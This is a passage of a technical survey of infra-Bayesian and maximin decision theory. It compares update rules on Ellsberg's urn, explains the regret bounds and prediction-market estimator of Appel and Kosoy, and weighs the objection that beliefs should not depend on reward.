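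*A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* instead derives separate conditioning, also known as full Bayesian updating, from axioms about preferences. For the urn, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Bet after "not yellow" if yellow pays 0 | Bet after "not yellow" if yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the best plan made beforehand | Red | Black |
| Condition every distribution | Red | Red |
| Condition only the likeliest distributions | Black | Black |
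| Infra-Bayesian update | Red | Black |

Separate conditioning and the maximum likelihood rule don't depend on the payoff for yellow, so each departs from the best plan in one of the two cases. The maximum likelihood rule also discards distributions that fall just short of the maximum, such as one that gave the observation a probability of 0.49 when another gave it 0.50. The infra-Bayesian update follows the best plan in both cases, but an agent that uses it needs the reward function as well as the observation to form its updated beliefs.

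### When nature makes its choice

In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2011) argue that apparent inconsistency of this kind comes from confusing two games. In one of their examples, an agent sees a binary signal X and then predicts a binary quantity Y. It knows that Y = 1 has probability 2/3, but it knows nothing about how X and Y are related. The best plan is to ignore the signal and predict 1, which is right two-thirds of the time.

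After either signal, however, separate conditioning leaves every probability of Y = 1 from 0 to 1 possible, a widening called dilation. The agent now does best by tossing a coin, which is right only half the time, and it knows before it looks that either signal will have this effect. Under the infra-Bayesian update, with g set to what the best plan would earn after the other signal, predicting 1 has value 1 and predicting 0 has value 0, so the agent keeps to its plan.

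The two games differ in when an opponent, whom Grünwald and Halpern call a bookie, picks a distribution from the set. If the bookie picks before the signal, the plan made beforehand is right both before and after the signal. If the bookie picks after seeing the signal, separate conditioning is right at both times. The agent is inconsistent only if it plans for one game and then acts as if it were in the other. If the bookie picks later, a signal can leave the agent worse off because the bookie can use it too.

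This is a good reason to follow the best plan in Ellsberg's urn, because someone filled the urn before the draw and nobody can swap the black balls for red ones after the announcement. The case for separate conditioning is stronger when nature can respond to what the agent has just observed. As Grünwald and Halpern point out, real agents usually don't face a bookie, so the modeller has to decide which game better describes the uncertainty.

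### Updating without the reward function

Grünwald and Halpern credit Epstein and Schneider (2003) with proving that separate conditioning always agrees with the best plan, whatever the loss function, if the set is rectangular and every distribution in it gives every observation a positive probability. A set is rectangular here if it contains every combination of the observation probabilities and conditional distributions found among its members. The reward the agent would get if A didn't occur then can't hedge a bet on A, so the agent can rank its options without knowing that reward.

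An agent can make any set rectangular by adding the missing combinations, but this discards some of what it knows. In the urn, the probability of "not yellow" ranges from 1/3 to 1, and so does the probability of red given "not yellow". Their product is always 1/3, but the rectangular set drops this constraint. It includes an urn with 10 red balls and an urn with 90, although the agent knows that there are 30. Over this larger set, red is the best bet both before and after the announcement, even if yellow pays 1. The agent is now consistent, but in the actual urn its plan guarantees 1/3 instead of 2/3.

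Making a set rectangular can also prevent the agent from learning. In another example from Grünwald and Halpern, with numbers filled in, one of two distributions is right. Under the first, the signal is 0 with probability 0.9, and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 given a signal of 0 and 0.1 given a signal of 1. Under the second, the signal is 0 with probability 0.1, and the probability that Y = 1 is 0.1 given a signal of 0 and 0.9 given a signal of 1. Always predicting 1 is therefore right with probability 0.82 under both distributions.

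A signal of 0 is good evidence for the first distribution, and the infra-Bayesian update preserves the prediction that Y is 1. In the rectangular version, nature can combine a 0.9 chance of a signal of 0 with a 0.1 chance that Y is then 1. The signal no longer helps the agent predict Y, and the agent can guarantee at most 0.5, by tossing a coin.

Rectangularity isn't always necessary for consistency. Suppose Y is either certain to be 0 or certain to be 1, and the signal is an unrelated fair coin toss. This set of two distributions is not rectangular, because it contains no distribution in which Y depends on the signal. Even so, Grünwald and Halpern show that separate conditioning gives an optimal plan for every loss function. But the signal in this example carries no information about Y.

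Hanany and Klibanoff (2007) keep both the original set and dynamic consistency by conditioning only some of the distributions. The agent selects these based on the observation, the options it had and the plan it chose. In the urn, if yellow pays 1, the agent could discard every distribution with fewer than 20 black balls and condition the rest. The bet on black would then have a lower expectation of 2/5 and the bet on red 1/3, so the agent would follow its plan to bet on black. If yellow pays 0, it could keep the whole set and bet on red. The updated beliefs remain an ordinary credal set, unlike in infra-Bayesianism. But two agents who start with the same set and hear the same announcement may end up with different beliefs if they had different options or made different plans.

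## Learning a set of models from interaction

The infra-Bayesian update keeps an agent to its original plan, but it does not guarantee that the agent will learn which of its hypotheses are true, nor does it limit the reward the agent loses while learning. Appel and Kosoy prove limits on this loss for an algorithm that learns from its own interactions. Their benchmark, the agent's choice of actions and, less expectedly, its estimates of what it will observe all depend on the reward function.

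### Regret against a true hypothesis

The agent acts for T rounds. In each round it takes an action a, sees an observation o and receives a reward r(a, o) between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis H assigns a credal set H(a) to each action. An environment is consistent with H if, after every history, its distribution over observations for each action a belongs to H(a). H is then a true hypothesis. Learning in episodes fits the same description if an action is a policy for a whole episode and an observation is everything that happens in it.

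Let v(H, a) be the lowest expected reward of action a over H(a). As before, v(H) is the best guarantee under H, which here is the highest v(H, a) over all actions. The algorithm's regret against H is

T · v(H) − the algorithm's expected total reward,

in the worst environment consistent with H.

Research on adversarial learning more often uses the best fixed policy in hindsight as the benchmark. Appel and Kosoy avoid this benchmark because Yi Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that, for some robust Markov decision processes, regret against it must grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The maximin benchmark is less demanding. Suppose H guarantees a reward of 0.5 for one action and 0.2 for another, but the first actually yields 0.5 and the second 0.9. An agent that always takes the first action has no regret against H, although always taking the second would have yielded 0.4 more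 per round.

### Which true hypothesis counts

Several hypotheses can be true at once, because each may constrain a different part of the world. If an algorithm has low regret against every hypothesis in its class, its average reward is close to or above the highest v(H) among the true hypotheses. The reward function determines which true hypothesis has the highest v(H).

For example, suppose a machine shows a card in each round. The colour hypothesis is that the card is red with probability at least 0.8, and the shape hypothesis is that it shows a circle with probability at least 0.8. Neither hypothesis constrains anything else, and both are true. The agent can make a guess that earns 1 if it is right, or pass and earn 0.3.

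| What the agent must guess | v for the colour hypothesis | v for the shape hypothesis | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Shape | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both at once | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

An agent rewarded for guessing colours has to exploit the colour hypothesis but can ignore the shape hypothesis, even after thousands of cards. The reverse is true for an agent rewarded for guessing shapes.

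The last row shows a limit of the guarantee. If both hypotheses are true, a card is a red circle with probability at least 0.6, so guessing "red circle" guarantees twice as much as passing. But neither hypothesis alone supports that guess, so an agent that always passes has no regret. The designer can raise the benchmark to 0.6 by adding a third hypothesis that combines the two constraints.

### Bandits with credal sets

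The framework generalises the one that *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) developed for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and no state carries over between rounds. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed expected reward. In the adversarial version, rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds. If there are infinitely many arms, however, the reward within each round must still vary regularly from arm to arm. Kosoy requires this regularity only of the credal set.

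One of her examples is a controller that sets traffic lights. A main road crosses the road to a beach at one junction and the road to a cinema at another. The average total number of leisure trips is constant, but residents may divide them between the beach and the cinema differently each day, for any reason, including how the lights are set. A hypothesis specifies the average numbers of leisure trips and main-road trips, but not how the leisure trips are divided. The reward is minus the total time drivers wait at red lights.

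Suppose the lights repeat every 60 seconds. If a light is red for x seconds of each cycle, drivers wait x²/120 seconds on average. With 20 seconds of red on the beach road and 40 on the cinema road, the worst case is that everyone goes to the cinema and waits 13.3 seconds on average. The controller should therefore give both roads the same red time. The best red time is 30 seconds if there are twice as many leisure trips as main-road trips, and 40 seconds if there are equally many. The controller has to learn the two averages, but it doesn't have to predict whether people will prefer the beach. If the reward counted only waiting on the main road, the controller wouldn't need the averages either, because it would keep that road green for as long as the rules allow.

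For problems of this kind, Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than the square root of T, up to logarithmic factors. Her result requires observations that contain more than the reward. In her linear setting, each credal set corresponds to a flat slice through the space of average outcomes. If the agent observed only its reward, that space would be a line segment. A slice would then be either a single point, as in an ordinary stochastic bandit, or the whole segment, which represents total ignorance. A hypothesis could instead set a lower limit on the expected reward, but Kosoy found that simple examples of this often have poor regret bounds.

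### Balancing reward against information

To learn which hypotheses are true, the agent sometimes has to take actions that look worse than others. Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced the decision-estimation coefficient to measure how much reward the agent loses by doing this when each hypothesis is a single environment. Appel and Kosoy adapt it to hypotheses with credal sets.

They need a measure of how well a hypothesis fits the agent's current belief. The squared Hellinger distance between distributions p and q is

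D²(p, q) = 1 − the sum over o of √(p(o) · q(o)),

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never give the same observation. For two credal sets, the distance from C to C′ is the largest distance from a member of C to its nearest member of C′. This distance is asymmetric. Suppose the belief is that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and the hypothesis is that the probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The squared distance from the belief to the hypothesis is 0, because 0.7 lies in the interval. In the other direction it is 0.033, because 0.9 is some way from 0.7. The agent needs the first direction, since nature can choose 0.7 forever under this hypothesis, and the hypothesis should not count as inaccurate for also allowing choices that nature doesn't make.

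The coefficient describes a small game. Given a belief B, the agent chooses probabilities for its actions. An opponent then puts weights on the hypotheses, adding up to at most 1. The weighted average of the squared distances from B to the hypotheses, taken over the agent's actions, may not exceed ε². The opponent tries to maximise the weighted sum of

v(H) − the agent's expected reward under B,

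and the coefficient is the lowest value to which the agent can hold this sum. The agent can keep it low by earning nearly as much as any plausible hypothesis guarantees, or by taking actions whose results would expose a hypothesis that doesn't fit.

Suppose an old machine always pays 0.5, while a new one shows a green or a red light and pays 1 on green. The agent believes that green has probability 0.3. One hypothesis matches this belief, while under a second, optimistic hypothesis, green has probability at least 0.8. If the agent uses only the old machine, it learns nothing about the new one and may be earning 0.3 per round less than the optimistic hypothesis guarantees. If it uses the new machine with probability q, it expects to earn 0.2q less per round than with the old machine alone, but the opponent can then give the optimistic hypothesis a weight of at most ε²/(0.136q). Here 0.136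 is the squared distance between 0.3 and 0.8.

For ε² = 0.01, the best q is about 0.33 and the coefficient for this belief is about 0.13. For ε² = 0.0001, both fall by a factor of ten. A longer horizon allows a smaller ε, so the agent can space its experiments further apart.

The expected reward and v(H) depend on the reward function, but the distances don't. Suppose the new machine paid 1 on red instead. Its expected reward under the agent's belief would be 0.7, and neither hypothesis would guarantee more than that. The coefficient would be 0, and the agent would use the new machine every time without giving up any reward for information.

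### From estimates to decisions

The Estimations-to-Decisions algorithm of Appel and Kosoy, also adapted from Foster and colleagues, repeats four steps:

1. An estimator turns the history into a belief, which gives a distribution over observations for each action.
2. The agent computes the action probabilities that minimise the coefficient for this belief, and draws an action from them.
3. It receives an observation.
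4. It sets aside every hypothesis whose total squared distance from the beliefs so far, averaged over the action probabilities used, exceeds a limit β.

The limit β is the estimator's accuracy bound, so the total for a true hypothesis stays below β with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm sets ε² = β/T.

An accuracy bound is enough to control regret when each hypothesis is a single environment, but not when it is a set of environments. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a true hypothesis under which an arm returns at least 0.7. The arm always returns 0.8, while the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. These predictions are perfectly accurate relative to the hypothesis, because 0.9 is one of the values it allows. But if a second arm always returns 0.85, an agent that believes the predictions could choose the first arm forever and lose 0.05 per round, so its regret would grow in proportion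 to T.

The estimator therefore also needs an optimism bound α, a limit on the total over all rounds of

the expected reward under the belief − the actual expected reward.

This bound is defined in terms of reward, so whether an estimator meets it depends on the reward function. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9, the estimates are too optimistic for an agent rewarded for heads. For an agent rewarded for tails, the same estimates are too pessimistic, and the optimism bound permits that.

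The proof splits the agent's shortfall in each round into two parts. The gap between v(H) and the reward that the agent expects is what the coefficient limits, and α limits the total gap between the reward it expects and the reward it gets. Together they give

regret ≤ 2T · c(ε) + α + 2Tδ,

where c(ε) is the coefficient for the belief that makes it highest, and the last term covers the chance that one of the estimator's bounds fails.

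If c(ε) shrinks in proportion to some power of ε, and suitable estimators exist, an algorithm can keep regret to order T^p for some p < 1. If c(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this. There is a gap between the upper and lower bounds on regret. For example, when c(ε) is proportional to the square root of ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), ignoring the contribution from estimation.

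### A prediction market with a pessimist

Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator that meets both bounds by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some share of the total wealth. Another bettor always predicts a uniform distribution and has a tiny share, only to prevent division by zero. A pessimistic bettor starts with about half the wealth. The market's odds are the agent's belief.

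For each action a, the market picks the distribution p that minimises the sum of

- each hypothesis's wealth × 2D²(p → H(a)), where the arrow marks the direction of the distance, and
- the pessimist's wealth × η × the expected reward of a under p,

with a similar small term for the uniform bettor. For T of at least 3, η is √(ln 2 / T).

After the observation, the bets pay out. The bettor for H bets on the distribution q in H(a) that is closest to the odds p, and its wealth changes by a factor of √(q(o)/p(o)) + D²(p → H(a)). If p already lies in H(a), this factor is 1 and the bettor wins or loses nothing. If the odds on a green light are 0.3 and the hypothesis is that green has probability at least 0.8, the factor is 1.77 on green and 0.67 on red. The bettor breaks even on average if the odds are right, and gets richer over time if its hypothesis is true. The pessimist's wealth changes by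 a factor of

1 + η × (expected reward under p − actual reward),

so it gains whenever the market overestimates the reward.

The odds that minimise the sum also keep total wealth constant whatever the observation, so no bettor can own more than that total. If the beliefs were persistently far from a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would grow without limit, so the beliefs' total inaccuracy must be bounded. The same argument applied to the pessimist bounds the total overestimate of reward. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the total squared distance from a true hypothesis is at most 12.2, and the total overestimate is at most about 470, or 0.047 per round.

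The estimator thus uses the reward function only in the pessimist's term in the sum that sets the odds and in the update of the pessimist's wealth. The other bettors' rules do not use the reward function, although the pessimist influences the odds they bet against.

The effect on the agent's beliefs can be large. Suppose the only hypothesis is that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and T is 10,000. The hypothesis's term is 0 throughout that interval, so even a weak influence from the pessimist moves the market's probability of heads to one end. Before the first toss, that probability is about 0.496 if the agent earns 1 for heads, where the worst case is 0.5, and about 0.901 if it earns 1 for tails, where the worst case is 0.9.

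An agent that needed only accurate forecasts could omit the pessimist. The accuracy bound would still hold, because its proof uses only the true hypothesis's bettor and the constant total wealth. But without the pessimist, the agent would lose the optimism bound and therefore its guarantee on reward.

The market works only with finitely many hypotheses. For an infinite class, Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is close to one of them, then enlarge the credal sets of each chosen hypothesis until they contain those of its neighbours. If a neighbour is true, the enlarged hypothesis is also true, though less precise. By contrast, a Bayesian who replaced one distribution with a nearby one would usually be left with a false hypothesis.

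### The regret bounds

Appel and Kosoy apply these methods to robust Markov decision processes with S states and A actions, which the agent faces in T episodes of H steps each (H is a number here, not a hypothesis). Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they compare their bound with that of Tian and colleagues, who studied a player learning a game against an opponent whose actions it can't see:

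| Result | Order of the regret bound | Increase if T grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | H² · (S A T²)^(1/3) | about 22-fold |
| Appel and Kosoy | H · √(S³ A T) | 10-fold |

The new bound is lower for large T, but it grows much faster with the number of states. One factor of H in the older bound arises because Tian and colleagues did not limit the total reward of an episode the way Appel and Kosoy do. With that factor removed from the older bound, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds about S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for 10 states and 4 actions.

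To prove the bound, Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a weaker surrogate that depends on rewards. At each step and state, the surrogate constrains only one recommended action, requiring that the expected sum of the immediate reward and some number assigned to the next state be at least a constant c. If that number is the value of the next state, this is the guarantee that the robust Bellman equation computes. The surrogate is true if the original hypothesis is, and low regret against the surrogate implies low regret against the original. The surrogate omits everything else that the original implied about the transitions. An agent whose reward function changed would therefore need different surrogates, even if nature's constraints stayed the same.

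For linear bandits, where each hypothesis is a point in a Z-dimensional space, Appel and Kosoy reduce the regret bound's dependence on dimension from Z², in Kosoy's thesis, to Z. Both bounds grow as √T and are larger when a credal set meets the boundary of the space of distributions at a shallow angle.

These results concern how many rounds the agent needs, not how much computation. The algorithms are not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves √T regret for robust Markov decision processes. Such an algorithm exists for players who can see their opponent's actions, but an agent normally cannot observe nature's choice of distribution.

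### An efficient special case

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, for a class of linear bandits. The set of arms and the set of possible outcomes are both Euclidean balls. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome.

The learner combines each arm and its average observed outcome into one vector. If a hypothesis is true, the exact vectors all lie in a fixed subspace, and the learner uses an ellipsoid to record the directions it has seen so far. The ellipsoid determines a set of possible average outcomes for each arm, and the learner plays the arm with the highest worst-case reward over its set. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it. This happens only a logarithmic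 number of times. If the average falls inside, the learner has earned at least the worst-case reward it calculated. This simple version has regret of order T^(2/3). An improved version adds a penalty for outcomes outside the ellipsoid and stops playing an arm as soon as there is enough evidence, which reduces the regret to √T. Kosoy and Pathak credit the language model GPT-6 Astra with this improvement, and they also used language models to draft the proofs in the appendix.

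The reward function matters less here than in the prediction market. It determines which arm the learner plays, and so which data the learner collects, but the same arms and outcomes give the same ellipsoid under any reward function. The market must have one distribution for each action before the agent acts, so it needs a pessimist to push that distribution towards low rewards. A learner that stores a set can instead find the worst member when it chooses an arm.

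Small changes to the setting make even finding the best arm under a known hypothesis NP-hard. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex, the shape of the set of all probability distributions over finitely many outcomes, or if the arms form a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

### Experiments with a small agent

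In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian agent for reinforcement learning. The agent stores the corner points of an infradistribution, applies the infra-Bayesian update with its own reward function, and chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. With a single corner point and an ordinary prior, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits. On Newcomb's problem, with the rules given in advance, it chose the better policy at every level of predictor accuracy.

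Another test used two arms whose chances of paying 1 could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4 per round. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some chose the first arm. As Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm, so this test mainly shows that an arbitrary prior can lead to a poor choice.

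In the most informative experiment, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agents did not know which was which. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated whether the world was risky as ambiguous and used an ordinary prior for the rest. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that either chose greedily or used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis from the current beliefs and acts as if it were true. They measured regret against the best policy for the actual world.

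| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
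| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents whose prior was badly wrong, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent whose prior was right. The tradeoff was high regret in mostly safe worlds, where its median was 39.6. If each run lasted 100 rounds and each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, which would fit the figures, this regret means that the agent chose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100.

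The same reading suggests that a Bayesian wouldn't need an accurate prior to avoid the trap. Once it knew which arm gave a reward more often, it would value that arm at 0.7 − 10u and the other at 0.3, where u is the probability it assigns to a risky world. It would then choose the other arm for any u above 4%. The experiment includes priors of 1% and 99%, but no moderate prior such as 50%, under which a Bayesian would probably have been as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent.

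The infra-Bayesian agent loses a lot of reward in safe worlds because it pools safe and risky worlds in one set, as Ingrid pooled her hypotheses about Omega. With separate hypotheses and a prior weight of 1% on risk, it would have played much like the Bayesian agent. Its choice also depends on the size of the rewards. If the penalty for a catastrophe were 10 instead of 1,000, with the same probabilities, the trapped arm would still be worth 0.6 in a risky world, and the agent would choose it.

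The implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Part of this growth comes from their benchmark. In the test with changing chances, an agent that always chooses the second arm has no regret against the maximin value of 0.4. Their agent also chooses greedily and uses neither the decision-estimation coefficient nor the prediction market, so the experiments do not test Appel and Kosoy's bounds.

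## The objection that learning should not depend so strongly on reward

The infra-Bayesian update uses the reward function to revise beliefs, and Appel and Kosoy's prediction market uses it to set the odds. This looks like a defect if the agent's goal may change, because facts that it learned while pursuing one goal may be useful for the next. As an argument, the objection runs:

1. An agent that learns in increments should keep what it has learned when its goal changes.
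2. A Bayesian agent can do this, because its posterior depends only on its prior and its data.
3. A maximin agent lets its reward function into both its updates and its learning guarantee.
4. Maximin theories are therefore a poor account of incremental learning.

Research on continual learning supports the objection's starting point. According to *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent that builds up skills over a long life must keep learning new things while retaining old knowledge that is still useful. The claim about Bayesian agents follows from Bayes' rule, which has no term for reward.

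In a forum discussion, a reader of Kosoy and Appel's work raised a related worry. The reader asked whether some aspect of reality should determine which set an agent holds, and suspected that the theory instead allows one to find a set that rationalises whatever the agent does. The example was an infradistribution over the outcomes 0 and 1 with two pairs, one giving weight 3 to outcome 0 and the other giving weight 1 to outcome 1. An agent with $0.50 can bet at even odds. If it bets x on outcome 1, the value is the smaller of 3(0.5 − x) and 0.5 + x, which is highest at x = 0.25. With a credal set, the best bet would be everything or nothing. But no event has a probability of 3, so it is unclear what fact about the world this infradistribution expresses.

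According to a reply in the same discussion, a credal set represents the claim that the true distribution is inside it, and guarantees a minimum expected reward if that claim is true. For a more general infradistribution, the guaranteed minimum varies with the true distribution. This gives infradistributions a clear meaning, but the meaning is partly about reward, which is the point of the objection.

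### Temperature first, then position

Suppose that in each round a room is hot or cold, and a trolley in it is on the left or the right. Under hypothesis A, the room is hot with probability at least 0.9 in every round, and anything may happen to the trolley. Under hypothesis B, the trolley is on the left with probability at least 0.9 in every round, and anything may happen to the temperature, even in response to the agent's guesses. Both hypotheses are true. In each round the agent guesses the temperature and the position, then sees both. For the first 10,000 rounds, it earns a reward of 1 for each correct temperature guess. For the next 10,000, without warning, it earns the reward for each correct position guess instead.

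In the first task, A guarantees 0.9 per round and B guarantees 0. Low regret therefore means that the agent earns nearly 0.9 per round or more. It doesn't require the agent to learn anything about the trolley, because every policy earns at least the 0 that B guarantees. An agent that discarded all its trolley readings could do as well as one that used them.

When the reward switches, the forgetful agent can restart its learning algorithm with B still among its hypotheses. If regret grows as √T, ignoring constants, the agent loses about 100 of a possible 9,000 while it learns. The loss is small because the goal changes only once. If the goal changed every 100 rounds, the agent would lose about 10 after each restart, or 1,000 over 10,000 rounds.

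An agent that keeps only its infra-Bayesian posterior can do worse than the forgetful one. Suppose it starts with weight 1/2 on each hypothesis, guesses "hot" in the first round, and sees a hot room with the trolley on the left. The update multiplies each hypothesis's weight by how much its guarantee depends on what the agent receives after this observation. Under B, nature could have made the room cold and every later temperature guess wrong. B therefore guarantees 0 whatever the agent receives after seeing a hot room, so the update multiplies B's weight by 0.

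For A, with the total reward rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the multiplier is 0.9. If the agent received the full reward of 1 after this observation, nature's best choice would be to prevent the observation by moving the trolley to the right, and the agent would still expect 0.9. If the agent received 0, nature would make the observation certain, and the guarantee would be 0.

After one round, all the weight is on A. B is true and fits the observation perfectly, but its weight stays at 0 from then on. This does no harm in the first task, where B can't affect any choice. But in the second task, A guarantees nothing about the trolley, so the agent has no reason to guess "left", even after 10,000 rounds in which the trolley was nearly always on the left.

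If the agent had known from the start that the reward would switch, its reward function would have covered both tasks, and each hypothesis would have guaranteed 0.45 of the rescaled total. The multiplier would have been 0.45 for both hypotheses, so their weights would have stayed equal. The damage comes from a change of goal that the original reward function did not cover.

Appel and Kosoy's learning algorithm doesn't discard B this way, because it sets hypotheses aside by a distance that ignores reward. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 rounds, the total squared distance from a true hypothesis was at most 12.2, with probability at least 99%. A belief that gives "left" a probability below 1/2 has a squared distance of at least 0.106 from B. So if the market's odds on the trolley don't depend on the agent's guess, they can give "left" a probability below 1/2 in at most 115 rounds of the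 first task. The algorithm therefore learns about the trolley, though its regret bound alone doesn't imply this. The limit on overestimating reward doesn't carry over to the second task, because the pessimistic bettor has so far bet only on temperature rewards.

Knowledge about only part of the world doesn't have to involve reward. In *sleeping experts in the reflective solomonoff prior* (2025), Chiang and Wyeth study experts that predict only at certain times and "sleep", making no prediction, at others. If the temperature and position readings arrive in turn, one expert could predict only the temperatures and another only the positions. They use a version of Solomonoff induction, which mixes all the hypotheses in a very broad class and gives simpler ones more weight. Their version adds a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult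 it.

They prove that, on any sequence, this predictor's total surprise exceeds the experts' combined surprise on their own stretches by at most a constant, which depends on the length of the description of the experts and switching times. The proof doesn't assume a true environment. It covers finitely many switches, and Chiang and Wyeth say it is easy to extend to endless switching in a simple pattern. Such a predictor would keep both experts whatever the agent's goal was. But each expert has to give exact probabilities while awake, so "at least 0.9" would not be enough, and the result limits prediction error rather than lost reward.

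### Storing the hypotheses and the history

A maximin agent can store its original hypotheses and the history, and compute the update only when it has to act, instead of replacing what it knows with its updated beliefs. Neither the hypotheses nor the history contains a reward function. When the trolley starts to matter, the agent can redo the update from its original weights with the new reward function, and B will still be available.

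This may take little memory. Two guesses and two readings per round come to 4 bits, or 5 kilobytes over 10,000 rounds. But the record grows for as long as the agent runs, and a robot with a camera would add to it much faster. A Bayesian with a fixed list of environments can delete its history and keep one number for each environment. No such list is available for B, which contains infinitely many environments because nature may respond to everything that has happened.

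Computation is likely to be the larger difficulty, because the agent has to re-evaluate the branches that did not occur. With four possible observations per round, there are more than a million branches after ten rounds. Dynamic programming avoids listing them all if nature's choices are independent across branches, as they are within A and within B, but there may be no such shortcut for coupled sets.

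A change of goal also raises a problem that more memory can't solve. The update depends on reward so that the agent keeps to the plan it judged best beforehand, but an agent whose goal changes without warning never made a plan for the new goal. Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn and announces "not yellow" while the agent is pursuing a different goal. The agent then gets a new reward function that pays 1 for a correct bet on red or black. Under the infra-Bayesian update, it should bet on red if the new function would have paid less than 1/2 for a yellow ball, and on black if it would have paid more, even though yellow had already been ruled out when the agent got this function.

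The agent could apply the new reward function to the whole past and act as it would have if it had always had this goal. This preserves a guarantee that applied before the draw, but to a plan the agent didn't actually make. Alternatively, the agent could treat the change as a fresh start and condition every distribution separately, in which case it bets on red. This gives the best guarantee over the conditioned set, but urns that made the announcement unlikely can determine the choice. When the goal changes unexpectedly, the second option seems at least as reasonable, and it doesn't need the reward for yellow.

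Storing the original hypotheses therefore preserves the agent's knowledge, but it means accepting that the infra-Bayesian posterior is not a record of that knowledge. Anyone who inspected the posterior after the first temperature reading would wrongly conclude that the evidence had refuted B. In the essay *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth writes that a powerful learning algorithm with a human-readable knowledge base is harder to design than a powerful but opaque one. He doesn't direct this remark at infra-Bayesianism, and he thinks Kosoy and Appel should continue their work. But a designer who wanted a readable knowledge base would do better to display an infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses and history than its weights.

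### Reward also affects a Bayesian's data

A Bayesian's posterior depends only on its prior and its data, but its goal affects which data it collects. Suppose the agent can no longer see both readings and must choose between a thermometer and a camera in each round. In the first task, it earns 0.9 on average in a thermometer round and nothing in a camera round. A Bayesian that expects its reward to depend on temperature forever has no reason to look at the trolley. After 10,000 rounds, its beliefs about the trolley are unchanged, so it has learned nothing about the trolley to use in the second task. A maximin agent is in the same position. A regret limit of 100 would allow it to use the camera up to 111 times, but it could meet the limit without ever using it.

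This is a case of the conflict between exploration and exploitation, which *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* presents as part of the classical theory. The conflict can also stop a Bayesian agent from learning things that matter for its present goal. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) points out that, where one wrong action can cause a permanent loss, a Bayes-optimal agent avoids actions it considers dangerous and may never explore enough to correct its prior. Suppose the agent thinks that opening a door has a 1% chance of a reward of −1,000 and a 99% chance of a reward of 5. The expected reward for opening it is 4.95 − 10 = −5.05, so the agent leaves the door shut and never finds out whether it is safe.

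Thompson sampling avoids this because it chooses hypotheses at random, which makes the agent explore enough to learn the whole class of environments. In the door example, 99% of the time the agent would act as if the door were safe, so it would open it almost immediately. This is a good way to learn about doors, but an agent that behaves like this will eventually open a dangerous one.

The objector can accept all this and still insist that an infra-Bayesian's reward function influences what it concludes from its data, while a Bayesian's only influences which data it collects. If two Bayesians share a prior and one gives the other its data, they will have the same posterior, whatever their goals. They could even exchange posteriors and delete the data. Two infra-Bayesian agents with different goals can exchange data and hypotheses, but if they exchange posteriors, each may receive weights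 that are useless for its own goal.

### What a limited learner should model

Another reply is that an agent with limited memory shouldn't try to keep everything. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* connects limited capacity to the stability-plasticity dilemma, the conflict between preserving old knowledge and making room for new. Which old knowledge the agent should keep depends on the goals it may later have.

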